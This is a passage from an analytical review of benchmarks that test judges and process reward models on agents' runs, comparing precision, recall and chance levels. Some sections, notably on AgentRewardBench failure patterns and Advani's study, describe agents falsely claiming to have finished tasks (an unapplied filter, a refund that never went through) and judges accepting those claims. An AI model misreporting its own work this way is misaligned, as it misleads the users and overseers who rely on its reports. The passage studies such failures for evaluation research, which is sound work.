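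The absolute scores are low, for some PRMs partly because of the threshold. Skywork-PRM-7B had an overall F1 of 2.2, far below RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B's 12.0. But when He and colleagues took the section each PRM scored lowest, without using a threshold, that section contained an error in 31.6% of cases for Skywork, 12.6% for RLHFlow and 49.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B thus scored half as high outside mathematics as in it on MR-Ben, but no lower in science than in mathematics on DeltaBench. Differences between the two benchmarks' mathematics items probably explain much of this. MR-Ben uses short solutions to exam questions, averaging 6.8 steps, which closely resemble PRM training data. DeltaBench includes competition problems, and its solutions contain false starts and self-corrections. A math-trained PRM may therefore have little advantage on DeltaBench even in mathematics,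 so its similar scores across subjects there do not show that its skill transfers well.

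## AgentRewardBench: judging whether a web agent succeeded

AgentRewardBench tests judges on web agents' work, which is much further from mathematics than the material in MR-Ben or DeltaBench. However, it labels whole runs, not single actions. Lù and colleagues tested twelve judges on it, all of them prompted general language models. They did not test any PRMs trained on mathematics.

### The runs and the labels

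Four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.3 70B) served as the agents. They attempted 351 tasks from five existing benchmarks, except that Llama, which cannot read images, skipped the visual ones:

- WebArena has everyday tasks on self-hosted sites, such as a shop, a forum and a map.
- VisualWebArena has similar tasks that require the agent to understand images.
- AssistantBench has research questions that send the agent to the live web.
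- WorkArena has basic office tasks in the business software ServiceNow.
- WorkArena++ has longer office tasks with several parts.

This produced 1,302 trajectories, of which 1,106 form the test set. Six experts on web agents read the screenshots, the actions and the agent's stated reasoning, and could open the website itself if the screenshots were not enough. They then answered the three questions about success, side effects and loops. For example, an agent that buys several irrelevant products has caused side effects, and one that keeps clicking a disabled button is in a loop. (A second annotator relabeled one agent's WebArena runs and agreed on success in 89.3% of them.)

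### What the judges see

The judges had less information than the experts. Lù and colleagues tested two existing judges, AER and NNetNav, and a simplified one of their own that answers all the questions at once. The simplified judge receives the goal and, for each step, the web address, the action and the agent's reasoning. The only page it receives is the last one, either as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the page's elements.

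| Design | Model | What it sees of the run | Last page | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AER | GPT-4o | Actions and reasoning | Screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| NNetNav | Llama 3.3 70B | Another model's summary of how the pages changed | In the summary | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| Simplified | Llama 3.3 70B | Addresses, actions and reasoning | Accessibility tree | 67.7% | 79.0% |
| Simplified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Addresses, actions and reasoning | Screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
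| Simplified | GPT-4o | Addresses, actions and reasoning | Accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% |

GPT-4o with the accessibility tree had the highest precision, but the best few judges scored too close together to rank. NNetNav was clearly worse. It is the only design with information about every page, so having this information did not help in the form NNetNav uses.

A judge built on GPT-4o mini reached a precision of 64.5% with a screenshot of the last page and a surprisingly close 60.7% without it. The judge must have based most of its verdicts on the actions and the agent's own account of them.

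### Precision and its chance level

Lù and colleagues made precision their main measure because developers often train agents on the runs that a judge accepts. If the judge accepts a failed run, the agent is trained on incorrect behavior.

A judge that accepted runs at random would have a precision equal to the agents' success rate, which was 9% to 18% on WorkArena++, depending on the agent, and about 27% over the whole test set. The best judge's precision of 69.8% is far above that, but the runs it accepted would still make a poor training set, because about 106 of the roughly 351 had failed. Those failures are 30% of the accepted runs and about 10% of all runs, so the statement by Lù and colleagues that 30% of trajectories are wrongly marked as successful is true only of the accepted runs.

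Precision is also hard to compare across sets of tasks with different success rates. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, prefer the false-pass rate, the share of failed runs that the judge accepts. They argue that a false pass can put a broken agent into use, while a false fail only leads to a retry. The table gives both measures for the best judge. The success rates and false-pass rates are calculated from the published results.

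| Tasks | Test runs | Success rate (chance precision) | Precision | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 108 | 7% | 77.8% | 2% |
| VisualWebArena | 276 | 29% | 63.0% | 20% |
| WebArena | 310 | 38% | 70.2% | 24% |
| WorkArena | 64 | 58% | 94.6% | 7% |
| WorkArena++ | 348 | 15% | 63.0% | 6% |
| All | 1,106 | 27% | 69.8% | 13% |

The judge accepted only 6% of the failed runs on WorkArena++, compared with 24% on WebArena. Its precision was still lower on WorkArena++ because so few runs there succeed, which leaves many failures to accept by mistake.

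### Side effects and loops

The other two questions are about how the agent worked, so they are closer to what a step judge does. The judges did well at detecting loops and very badly at detecting side effects.

The experts found side effects in about 6.5% of the runs, so a judge that flagged every run would have a precision of about 6.5%. GPT-4o with the accessibility tree reached only 7.7%. It caught 91.7% of the runs with side effects, but it flagged more than three quarters of all runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a precision of 14.0%, about twice the baseline, but it missed almost two thirds of the runs with side effects.

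Loops occurred in about 53% of the runs. GPT-4o caught 96.9% of them with a precision of 80.4%. Loops are probably easy to find because the repeated actions are visible in the list of steps. To recognize a side effect, the judge has to determine what each action did to the website and whether the user would have wanted it.

### Rule-based checkers and the ranking of agents

The five original benchmarks come with their own checkers, programs that test whether a run meets conditions written for its task. Measured against the experts' judgments, the checkers had 83.8% precision, higher than any of the twelve judges, but only 55.9% recall. In one WebArena task, the user asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent gave Acadia National Park as the answer in a full sentence, and the checker rejected it because it accepts only the exact words "Acadia National Park".

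Checkers thus underestimate the agents' success rates, while the GPT-4o judge usually overestimates them. Both errors can distort a ranking because they affect some agents more than others. The table compares the success rates of two agents.

| Tasks | Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rule-based checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| WebArena | Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
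| VisualWebArena | GPT-4o | 35.9% | 47.8% | 17.4% |
| VisualWebArena | Qwen2.5-VL | 21.7% | 34.8% | 17.4% |
| WorkArena++ | GPT-4o | 18.4% | 11.5% | 4.6% |
| WorkArena++ | Qwen2.5-VL | 13.8% | 14.9% | 11.5% |
| All five | GPT-4o | 31.3% | 35.3% | 16.3% |
| All five | Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3% | 31.7% | 19.5% |

The experts rated GPT-4o above Qwen2.5-VL on WebArena, on WorkArena++ and overall, while the rule-based checkers reversed the order in all three cases. Lù and colleagues present this as a weakness of rule-based evaluation, but their own judge also reverses the order on WebArena and WorkArena++. Over all five benchmarks, the judge correctly ranks GPT-4o first, but by 3.6 points rather than the experts' 9.0. Some of these gaps are tiny. In the judge's results for WebArena, Qwen2.5-VL leads by two runs out of 78.

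The judge did not favor its own model here, but it may have overrated Qwen2.5-VL because that agent described its own work misleadingly. The appendix is supposed to report Qwen2.5-VL's runs separately, but it repeats the pooled figures, so it can't be used to confirm this.

A judge may not need high precision to rank agents well. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 judges on 931 runs by agents operating a phone. How closely a judge's ranking of agents matched the human ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the judge's F1 and 0.00 with its precision.

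There is weak evidence that higher precision makes a judge better for training agents. Two judges used for training were both 88.8% accurate, but one had a precision of 93.7% and the other 80.2%. The agent trained with the more precise judge had a best success rate 2.7 points higher on the easier tasks, but the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

### Four ways to accept a failed run

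Lù and colleagues read through a GPT-4o judge's mistakes and describe four common patterns.

In the first case, the agent misreads the screen and the judge accepts the error. A user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The Qwen2.5-VL agent opened the second product in the first row, an energy drink, and wrote that it was in the second row. The judge had no screenshot and repeated the claim.

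The second pattern is similar, except that the agent is wrong about its own success. In a WorkArena++ task, the agent had to filter a list by a unique ID. After several failed attempts, it wrote that it had applied the filter. The judge accepted this claim, although no filter was in place.

Sometimes the judge overlooks part of the instruction instead. This happened with the box of Cocoa Puffs, which the agent put in the cart but never bought. The judge made up the purchase itself, since the agent's closing message did not mention one.

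Finally, the judge may misunderstand what an action does. A user asked for the shortest driving time from an animal shelter in Pittsburgh to Schenley Park. The Qwen2.5-VL agent found the answer on the map but then used the action that reports a task as impossible, so the user never got a reply. The screenshot showed the travel time, and the judge counted the run as a success.

A view of the right page could have prevented the first mistake and perhaps the second. The other two need a different remedy because the judge already had the evidence. The list of actions contained no purchase in one case and the wrong final action in the other. A step judge that checked each action against the instruction might have caught both, but AgentRewardBench has no labels for testing this.

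These patterns vary by model. Wang and colleagues collected the phone runs that at least four of five judge designs misjudged. With an open Qwen model as the judge, 71 of the 78 errors were failed runs that it accepted, mostly because the agent had finished only part of the task or ignored a condition such as "nearest". With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 errors were successful runs that it rejected, often because the last screenshot no longer showed the evidence.

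### Newer judges on the same benchmark

The original judges are from 2024 and early 2025. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several later judges. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested recent models on 292 of the test runs, about 32% of which had succeeded. His judges saw no screenshots, and he shortened the agent's reasoning and the final page.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Reported by |
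|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simplified judge | 69.8% | 83.1% | 75.9 | Lù and colleagues |
| Rule-based checkers | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67.1 | Lù and colleagues |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 82.0% | 47.8% | 60.4 | Wan and colleagues |
| CUAJudge (GPT-5-mini) | 75.2% | 53.6% | 62.6 | Wan and colleagues |
| SeekJudge-9B | 74.2% | 79.2% | 76.6 | Wan and colleagues |
| Kev-4B | 65.3% | 88.0% | 75.0 | Subramanian |
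| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 81.1% | 65.2% | 72.3 | Subramanian |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 89.3% | 54.3% | 67.6 | Subramanian |

Precision has risen well above 70%, but mostly in exchange for lower recall. Opus 5.5 accepted only about 6 of the 200 failed runs, but it also rejected 42 of the 92 successful ones. This makes it about as strict as the rule-based checkers. None of the newer judges has a much higher F1 than GPT-4o had in 2025, though the different samples and inputs make the comparison rough.

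A single pair of precision and recall figures can be misleading because both depend on the judge's threshold. Kev-4B, a small model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability instead of text, has a higher F1 than Opus 5.5. But when Subramanian raised Kev-4B's threshold to reach 81.8% precision, its recall fell to 29.3%.

AUROC avoids this problem. It is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Opus 5.5 scored 0.933, GPT-5.6 with reasoning 0.918 and Kev-4B 0.887. Lù and colleagues' judges gave only yes-or-no answers, so they have no AUROC.

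SeekJudge-9B comes closest to combining high precision with high recall. It turns the run into a short text timeline, then queries screenshots one at a time. Wan and colleagues designed it this way because extra screenshots lowered a judge's F1 even when the decisive one was always included. *CODA* (2025) describes a simpler way to raise precision on AgentRewardBench, which is to accept a run only if repeated votes all agree.

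Side effects are still difficult for judges to detect. GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5 had F1 scores between 27 and 30, compared with about 12 for flagging every run. The models' scores are imprecise because only 19 of the 292 runs had side effects. Both models scored between 87 and 90 on detecting loops.

### Failed runs that end with a claim of success

An AUROC above 0.9 suggests that judges can usually recognize a failed run. But many failures on AgentRewardBench are probably obvious, because the agents often get stuck in loops. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) covers only the hard cases, in which the agent says it has finished but the records show otherwise. For example, an airline agent tells a customer that a refund has gone through, but the database contains no refund.

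Advani took these runs from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and mixed them with successful ones. Five judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini, had to tell the two apart. None reached an AUROC above 0.65 with any prompt, even when the prompt included the full task specification.

Advani's explanation is that the judges trust confident language. They rated runs in which the agent admitted failure as much less successful than runs in which it falsely claimed success. But deleting the agent's closing message raised Sonnet 4.5's AUROC only from 0.576 to 0.640 and GPT-4o's from 0.488 to 0.521, so the closing message cannot be the whole problem. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached about 0.83 on new tasks, so the transcripts contain useful clues. However, Advani had identified the false claims partly by their wording, which may have made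 them easier for the classifier to detect.

Better criteria have helped a little. Quinn and colleagues used runs with known outcomes to improve the written criteria for a 7-billion-parameter judge. On tau-bench, an earlier version of the same customer-service tasks, the judge's false-pass rate fell from 17.3% to 11.5%, a difference of only three runs.

It may help more to show the judge what the agent changed. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), the judge gets the task, the agent's output, a log of the agent's changes and one criterion to check, but not the trajectory. Its precision was 96.7% and its recall was 98.1%. These figures are not comparable with those on AgentRewardBench, because a single criterion is easier to check than a whole task.

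### Using run labels to test a step judge

AgentRewardBench could test a PRM if the PRM's lowest action score served as its verdict on the run. A good result would show that the PRM gives low scores somewhere in failed runs and not in successful ones, but not that the low scores fall on the right actions. In the cereal run, a PRM that gave a low score for the choice of product would get the same credit as one that gave a low score for the missing payment.

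Run labels are even less informative about the mistakes in successful runs. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that two GPT-6 judges, asked to locate the mistake in a run, answered "no mistake" for only 1 of 47 failed runs, but also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. GPT-5.5 and o3 were more inclined to answer "no mistake". The GPT-6 judges may have reported mistakes that weren't there, or they may have found real ones that did no lasting harm, and the outcome of a run isn't enough to determine which.

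Some faults also don't affect the result. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted single faults into correct runs at a simulated support desk. Four kinds of fault did not change the agent's final reply. A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, but it flagged the matching fault-free runs just as often, so it had not detected the faults. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. The desk follows a fixed script, and faults on real websites are likely to be harder to spot.

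## ToolPRMBench and WebPRMBench: choosing the better next action

Best-of-N selection over an agent's whole runs is often impractical because some actions cannot be undone. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that makes eight attempts to book a plane ticket and cannot get a refund. A judge is more useful if it compares possible actions before the agent takes one. ToolPRMBench, WebRewardBench and WebPRMBench test this ability by giving the judge the run so far and asking it to pick the correct next action from two or five candidates. Only ToolPRMBench's published results include math-trained PRMs, which scored close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

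### A copy command that needs a change of directory

ToolPRMBench covers agents that call tools, such as a calendar or a file system. Each item includes the agent's run so far, two candidate actions, and descriptions of the available tools.

In one item, the user asks the agent to find the files with "test" in their names, and the agent does so with a search tool. The user then wants the images and text files copied into a directory called "backup_tests". The judge has to choose between two next actions:

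- Call the copy command "cp" with the paths of the files.
- Call "cd" to change the working directory before copying anything.

The first action could work on an ordinary Unix computer, where "cp" accepts paths. In this simulated file system, however, "cp" requires the source and destination to be in the current directory, according to its description, so the correct action is "cd".

Both actions serve the user's request, so a judge cannot tell which is better from the request alone. It has to read the tool's description and keep track of the agent's current directory. Li and colleagues see this as a common kind of failure, in which the agent interprets the request correctly but breaks a rule of the tool.

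### Two ways to collect wrong actions

The items come from four existing benchmarks for tool use: GTA, ToolTalk, BFCL (the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard) and ToolSandbox. Li and colleagues report 984 items in total, though their breakdown by source adds up to 987. They used 542 items from BFCL and ToolSandbox for training and the other 445 for testing.

ToolPRMBench collects its wrong actions in two ways. The first, offline sampling, starts from a reference run that completes the task. To make an item from step 3, the researchers give a model the first two reference steps and ask it for the next action. If its answer matches the reference action in tool and key arguments, they discard it. Otherwise the reference action becomes the correct choice and the model's action the wrong one. The model's action is never carried out, and an item for step 4 starts from the first three reference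 steps. Each item therefore contains one mistake, preceded only by correct steps.

In online sampling, the model attempts the whole task, so it has to deal with the results of its earlier actions, as a real agent would. The researchers keep only the runs that fail. Another language model, given the failed run and either a reference run or a list of milestones, identifies the first wrong step and writes a corrected action. Each item consists of the agent's history up to that step, the action it took, and the correction. Li and colleagues used this method for interactive benchmarks such as BFCL and ToolSandbox.

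Both methods can produce bad items. An action that differs from the reference may still be a valid way to do the task, and the annotating model may mark the wrong step as the error. The researchers filtered the items mainly by having three language models vote on them. The correct and wrong actions also often have different authors, so a judge trained on such pairs could learn to recognize the author's style instead of the better action.

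### Scores near 50

The table shows the accuracy of selected judges on the four sets of test items. The average gives each set equal weight. Li and colleagues trained the three ToolPRM judges from Qwen3-4B, a general model with 4 billion parameters.

| Judge | GTA (118 items) | ToolTalk (86) | BFCL (111) | ToolSandbox (130) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
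| Web-Shepherd-8B | 52.0 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 43.4 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7 | 69.4 | 36.9 | 67.0 | 50.8 |
| Math-Shepherd | 59.3 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.9 |
| Llemma-7b-prm | 41.5 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 60.8 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.5 | 66.2 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
| ToolPRM-Base | 38.1 | 65.1 | 47.7 | 77.7 | 57.1 |
| ToolPRM-CoT | 55.1 | 56.9 | 57.7 | 83.0 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.1 | 86.7 | 40.8 | 75.3 | 73.2 |
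| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |

With this many items, a judge guessing at random would usually average between 45 and 55. The three mathematical judges and Web-Shepherd, a PRM trained on web navigation, all score in that range. The commercial models score more than 20 points higher.

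The four judges' separate scores do not look like guessing, although their averages do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores range from 29.7 on GTA to 69.4 on ToolTalk. Random guessing would almost never score as low as 29.7 on GTA's 118 items, and always picking the action this judge rejected there would be right 70% of the time. If all four judges were guessing, about one of their 16 scores would fall outside the 95% range for its set. Nine do, five above the range and four below.

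These judges therefore distinguish between the actions, but not reliably by correctness. They may have a fixed preference for some surface feature, such as longer actions or plain text over a tool call, that could accompany the right answer in one set and the wrong answer in another.

### Doubts about the mathematical judges

Li and colleagues list Qwen2.5-Math-7B among the PRMs, but that is the name of a language model for solving mathematics problems. The Qwen team built PRMs on top of it, with names such as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The ToolPRMBench paper cites the technical report on the problem-solving model. The score of 50.8 may therefore belong to a model not trained to judge steps, or to a PRM listed under a shortened name. Without that score, the evidence on math-trained PRMs comes only from Math-Shepherd and Llemma, neither of which was among the better PRMs on the mathematical benchmarks.

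It is also unclear how these PRMs chose between the two actions. The standard prompt shows both actions and asks for a short rationale and the name of the better one. A language model can answer that prompt, but a PRM such as Math-Shepherd's only produces scores. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers compared the two actions' scores, or how they turned a history full of tool descriptions into the numbered solution steps that such a PRM takes as input.

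A developer can still conclude from these scores that an off-the-shelf mathematical PRM is a poor choice for judging tool calls. The scores are weaker evidence that mathematical training causes the poor performance, since general models of similar size, such as Qwen3-4B, also score near 50.

### Training a judge on tool calls

The ToolPRM judges show how much training on the task can improve a judge. ToolPRM-Base learned only to name the better action. ToolPRM-CoT learned to write a rationale first by imitating examples from GPT-5-mini. ToolPRM-GRPO added reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers to each item and is rewarded for those that pick the correct action.

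All the training items came from BFCL and ToolSandbox, so GTA and ToolTalk test whether the skill carries over to unfamiliar tools. The following averages are calculated from the scores above.

| Judge | BFCL and ToolSandbox (in training) | GTA and ToolTalk (not in training) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 34.0 | 64.9 |
| ToolPRM-Base | 62.7 | 51.6 |
| ToolPRM-CoT | 70.4 | 56.0 |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 78.2 | 79.0 |

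Learning from examples alone made the judge better at evaluating calls to familiar tools but worse with unfamiliar ones. ToolPRM-Base lost 13 points on the two new sets and ended close to chance. Only reinforcement learning improved results on both familiar and unfamiliar tools.

ToolPRM-GRPO's lead over the three commercial models comes entirely from BFCL, where all three score below 50, which is odd for models this capable. On the other three sets, ToolPRM-GRPO averages 76.0 and each commercial model averages about 84 or 85. Coming within nine points of them is still a good result for a 4-billion-parameter model, and it costs far less to run.

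Li and colleagues also tried training on mistakes that a model had inserted into correct runs from GTA and ToolTalk. This raised the GTA scores of both ToolPRM-Base and ToolPRM-GRPO by more than 22% in relative terms. On ToolTalk, ToolPRM-Base became slightly worse and ToolPRM-GRPO barely improved. Inserted mistakes seem to be a good substitute for real ones only in some settings.

### Benchmark scores and best-of-8 gains

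The researchers tested whether ToolPRMBench predicts practical usefulness by having different judges guide best-of-8 search on GTA and BFCL tasks. On both sets of tasks, a judge's accuracy on ToolPRMBench had a strong positive correlation with its effect on the agent's results. Judges with an accuracy below 50% often made the agent perform worse than it did without a judge.

The chance level would suggest this, since a judge that scores at chance should not improve results, and one that tends to prefer wrong actions should make them worse.

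This result is more encouraging than the one for PRMBench, where best-of-8 results barely correlated with the benchmark score. The judges here differ much more in skill, which makes a correlation easier to detect. But the search used tasks from GTA and BFCL, which also supplied some of the benchmark's items, so the correlation does not show that ToolPRMBench would predict gains with other tools.

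### WebRewardBench: one correct action among five

On the web, an action is typically clicking a numbered page element or typing text into a box. Kim and colleagues built WebRewardBench from 776 steps in 220 web tasks. Of these, 707 come from Mind2Web, a collection of human demonstrations on real websites, and 69 come from WebArena, for which the researchers recorded their own demonstrations.

Each step has the demonstrator's action and four rejected ones, which the researchers sampled from three language models. They used fixed rules to remove alternatives that might also be valid, then checked the remaining actions by hand. For example, if the demonstrator typed into a search box, clicking on the box first is not a mistake.

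The benchmark has three measures, each with its own chance level:

- **Step accuracy** is the share of steps at which the correct action gets the highest score. Random scores would achieve 20%.
- **Mean reciprocal rank** gives 1 point if the correct action comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on. Random scores would average (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 5, or about 46%.
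- **Trajectory accuracy** is the share of tasks in which the correct action comes first at every step. For a three-step task, random scores would succeed 0.8% of the time (0.2³).

Kim and colleagues' own judge, Web-Shepherd, first writes a checklist of subgoals for the task. It then marks each subgoal as "Yes", "In Progress" or "No" in light of the proposed action. Each subgoal scores the probability of "Yes" plus half the probability of "In Progress", and the action's score is the average across the checklist. Suppose a checklist has four subgoals, where the first is certainly "Yes", the second has a 10% probability of "Yes" and an 80% probability of "In Progress", and the last two are certainly "No". The action scores (1 + (0.1 + 0.4) + 0 + 0) / 4, or 0.375.

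The next table gives step accuracy, averaged over the benchmark's four subsets. The judges received the page as text. Without a checklist, they rated each action from 1 to 5.

| Judge | No checklist | Checklist supplied | Judge's own checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.7 | 40.7 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 25.8 | 34.8 | 28.1 |
| GPT-4o | 31.6 | 50.9 | 35.9 |
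| Web-Shepherd-3B | not given | 81.2 | 78.7 |
| Web-Shepherd-8B | not given | 86.1 | 81.9 |

GPT-4o-mini's 11.7% is well below chance, probably because of ties. A judge that rates most actions 4 out of 5 rarely gives the correct one the sole highest score. A comparison by Kim and colleagues supports this explanation, as Web-Shepherd-3B's step accuracy fell from 77.0% to 60.7% when they used its plain answers instead of its probabilities. A low score on this benchmark can therefore reflect coarse ratings as well as poor judgment.

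Ties cannot explain all of Web-Shepherd's lead, because the 3B version still reached 75.2% with five plain answers averaged. The checklist helps the general models a great deal, but much of the benefit disappears when they have to write it themselves. Screenshots did not help. With a supplied checklist, GPT-4o's average fell to about 43% when it also received an image of the page.

The paper's introduction contrasts Web-Shepherd's 85% trajectory accuracy on the WebArena part with GPT-4o-mini's 5%. These figures appear to be based on only 20 tasks, which would mean Web-Shepherd got 17 right and GPT-4o-mini got one. GPT-4o-mini had no checklist in that comparison, and with a checklist it got three right.

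### WebPRMBench and its two chance levels

*WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extended this design to 1,150 states, again with one correct and four rejected actions each. Pairing the correct action with each rejected one gives 4,600 pairs. The benchmark covers AssistantBench and WorkArena as well as Mind2Web and WebArena.

The correct actions come from successful runs. For the new material, the researchers took the runs from AgentRewardBench that had completed the task in the fewest steps, and annotators removed any remaining detours. The 707 Mind2Web states must have another source, because AgentRewardBench has no Mind2Web tasks. They are probably the same states as in WebRewardBench, which also has 707.

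Zhang and colleagues report two measures. Pairwise accuracy is the share of the 4,600 pairs in which the judge prefers the correct action, and its chance level is 50%. Best-of-N accuracy is the share of states in which the correct action beats all four alternatives. The paper does not state a chance level for this second measure, and there are two, depending on how the judge works:

- A judge that gives each action a separate random score puts the correct one first in one state out of five, or 20%.
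- A judge that compares two actions at a time and flips a coin for each comparison has to win four flips in a row. It succeeds in 1/16 of the states, or 6.25%.

Web-Shepherd scores actions separately, so 20% is the right baseline for it. The general models and WebArbiter, the researchers' own judge, compare actions in pairs, so for them a score of 20% would already show some skill.

A trained judge could also learn to use the type of action as a weak clue to whether the action is correct. Typing makes up 20.3% of the correct actions and only 8.3% of the rejected ones. By Zhang and colleagues' counts, an action that types text is correct 37% of the time, compared with 19% for all actions. They nevertheless write that the type gives no reliable signal, because clicks dominate among both correct and rejected actions.

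### Results on WebPRMBench

The first five columns of scores are best-of-N accuracy.

| Judge | Mind2Web (707 states) | WebArena (201) | AssistantBench (30) | WorkArena (212) | Average | Average pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-Shepherd-8B | 73.7 | 43.9 | 30.0 | 25.5 | 43.3 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.2 | 42.8 | 53.3 | 35.9 | 42.8 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.9 | 56.7 | 73.3 | 46.7 | 56.9 | 82.6 |
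| GPT-4o | 52.6 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 55.2 | 60.3 | 83.7 |
| GPT-5 | 62.4 | 71.6 | 63.3 | 64.6 | 65.5 | 82.1 |
| WebArbiter-7B | 89.5 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 70.2 | 74.6 | 89.2 |

GPT-5 has slightly lower pairwise accuracy than GPT-4o but higher best-of-N accuracy. If its four comparisons in each state were independent, a pairwise accuracy of 82.1% would give a best-of-N accuracy of about 45% (0.821⁴). It reaches 65.5% because its mistakes are concentrated in fewer states. For an agent that has to pick one action from several, this is better than the same number of mistakes spread over more states.

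WebArbiter-7B's average is 9.1 points above GPT-5's, but about three quarters of that lead comes from Mind2Web, which is also the source of WebArbiter's training data. Across the other three environments, the lead averages about three points. AssistantBench makes up a quarter of the overall average but has only 30 states, and WebArbiter's lead there is two states. A later version of WebArbiter, built on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, averages 76.7.

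Web-Shepherd was also trained on data from Mind2Web sites, but its skill transferred less well to other sites. On WorkArena's office software, the 3-billion-parameter version had a pairwise accuracy of 50.0% and a best-of-N accuracy of 21.2%, both at chance level. The 8-billion-parameter version did only slightly better. A judge trained on web navigation can therefore fail on other websites, even though that is a smaller change than going from mathematics to the web.

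One of Zhang and colleagues' cases shows how this can happen. The task is to create a milestone on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. Milestones are in the "Issues" section, but Web-Shepherd's checklist placed them under "Project information", so it preferred the click that led there. WebArbiter writes criteria suited to the current page instead of using a checklist, compares the two actions against those criteria, and names the better one. Here it chose "Issues".

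Training the same base model with reinforcement learning alone gave similarly uneven transfer. Best-of-N accuracy rose from 39.2% to 86.0% on Mind2Web but fell from 42.8% to 35.8% on WebArena. WebArbiter avoided this by first learning from explanations written by OpenAI's o3. Reinforcement learning made ToolPRM's skill carry over, but it also came after a stage of learning from examples. The order of training may matter more than the choice between reinforcement learning and learning from examples.

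### Conflicting results for Web-Shepherd

Web-Shepherd-8B picked the correct action at 95.7% of the WebArena steps in WebRewardBench, but at only 43.9% of those in WebPRMBench. The checklists supplied with WebRewardBench explain little of this gap, since the judge still scored 94.2% there using its own. WebPRMBench may have harder alternatives, because Zhang and colleagues drew them from a larger and stronger group of models. They may also have run Web-Shepherd under less favorable conditions. In either case, a score on WebArena steps means little unless the reader knows which alternatives the judge had to choose from.

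Results from tests with working agents are closer to those from the older benchmark. In these tests, the agent proposes five actions at each step and the judge picks one. The table shows the success rates Zhang and colleagues report on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 WebArena tasks. They took the Web-Shepherd figures from the earlier paper.

| Judge | GPT-4o-mini as agent | GPT-4o as agent |
|---|---|---|
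| None | 23.5% | 31.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.5% | 33.0% |
| Web-Shepherd-8B | 34.3% | 40.7% |
| WebArbiter-7B | 40.5% | 47.0% |

WebArbiter comes first here, as it does on WebPRMBench. GPT-4o-mini beats Web-Shepherd by 13 points on WebPRMBench's WebArena states but is far less useful for guiding real agents. Kim and colleagues also found Web-Shepherd more useful when they ran both judges themselves. With a checklist, GPT-4o-mini hardly changed the success rate of an agent built on the same model, and without one it lowered the rate from 23.6% to 15.8%. WebPRMBench therefore seems to underrate Web-Shepherd, at least for choosing among the actions an agent actually proposes.

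All these judges have to guess what an action will do. In one of WebArbiter's failures, the user wanted to see a to-do list, and the candidate actions were clicking the list's link and hovering over it. WebArbiter chose hovering because it seemed safer, but hovering had no effect on that page. The text version of a page does not show what hovering over a link does.

As a possible remedy, *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) gives the judge a prediction of the page that each action would lead to. The predictor learned from 7,730 points where different runs took different actions from the same page. During training, it described the expected result of one action, and another model had to tell from the description alone which of two real pages had followed. The predictor earned a reward when that model chose correctly, so it learned to mention the details that distinguish the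 pages. Adding its predictions improved the ranking of actions on WebPRMBench and the success rate of agents on WebArena-Lite.

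## AgentProcessBench and CUAStepBench: labelling every action

A judge can pick the better of two actions even when both are bad. To test whether it can recognize a bad action without comparing it to another, researchers need a label for each action an agent took. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides these labels for agents that call tools, and *CUAStepBench* (Wan and colleagues) provides them for agents that operate a computer. An older benchmark, *CUARewardBench*, labels only selected actions. The best judges do much better than chance on all three, but on *AgentProcessBench* several open models score lower than a judge that approves every action. None of the judges in these studies was a PRM trained on math.

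### The runs and the three labels

AgentProcessBench has 1,000 runs with 8,509 labelled steps. Five agents, ranging from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, each attempted the same 200 tasks, 50 from each of four existing sets.

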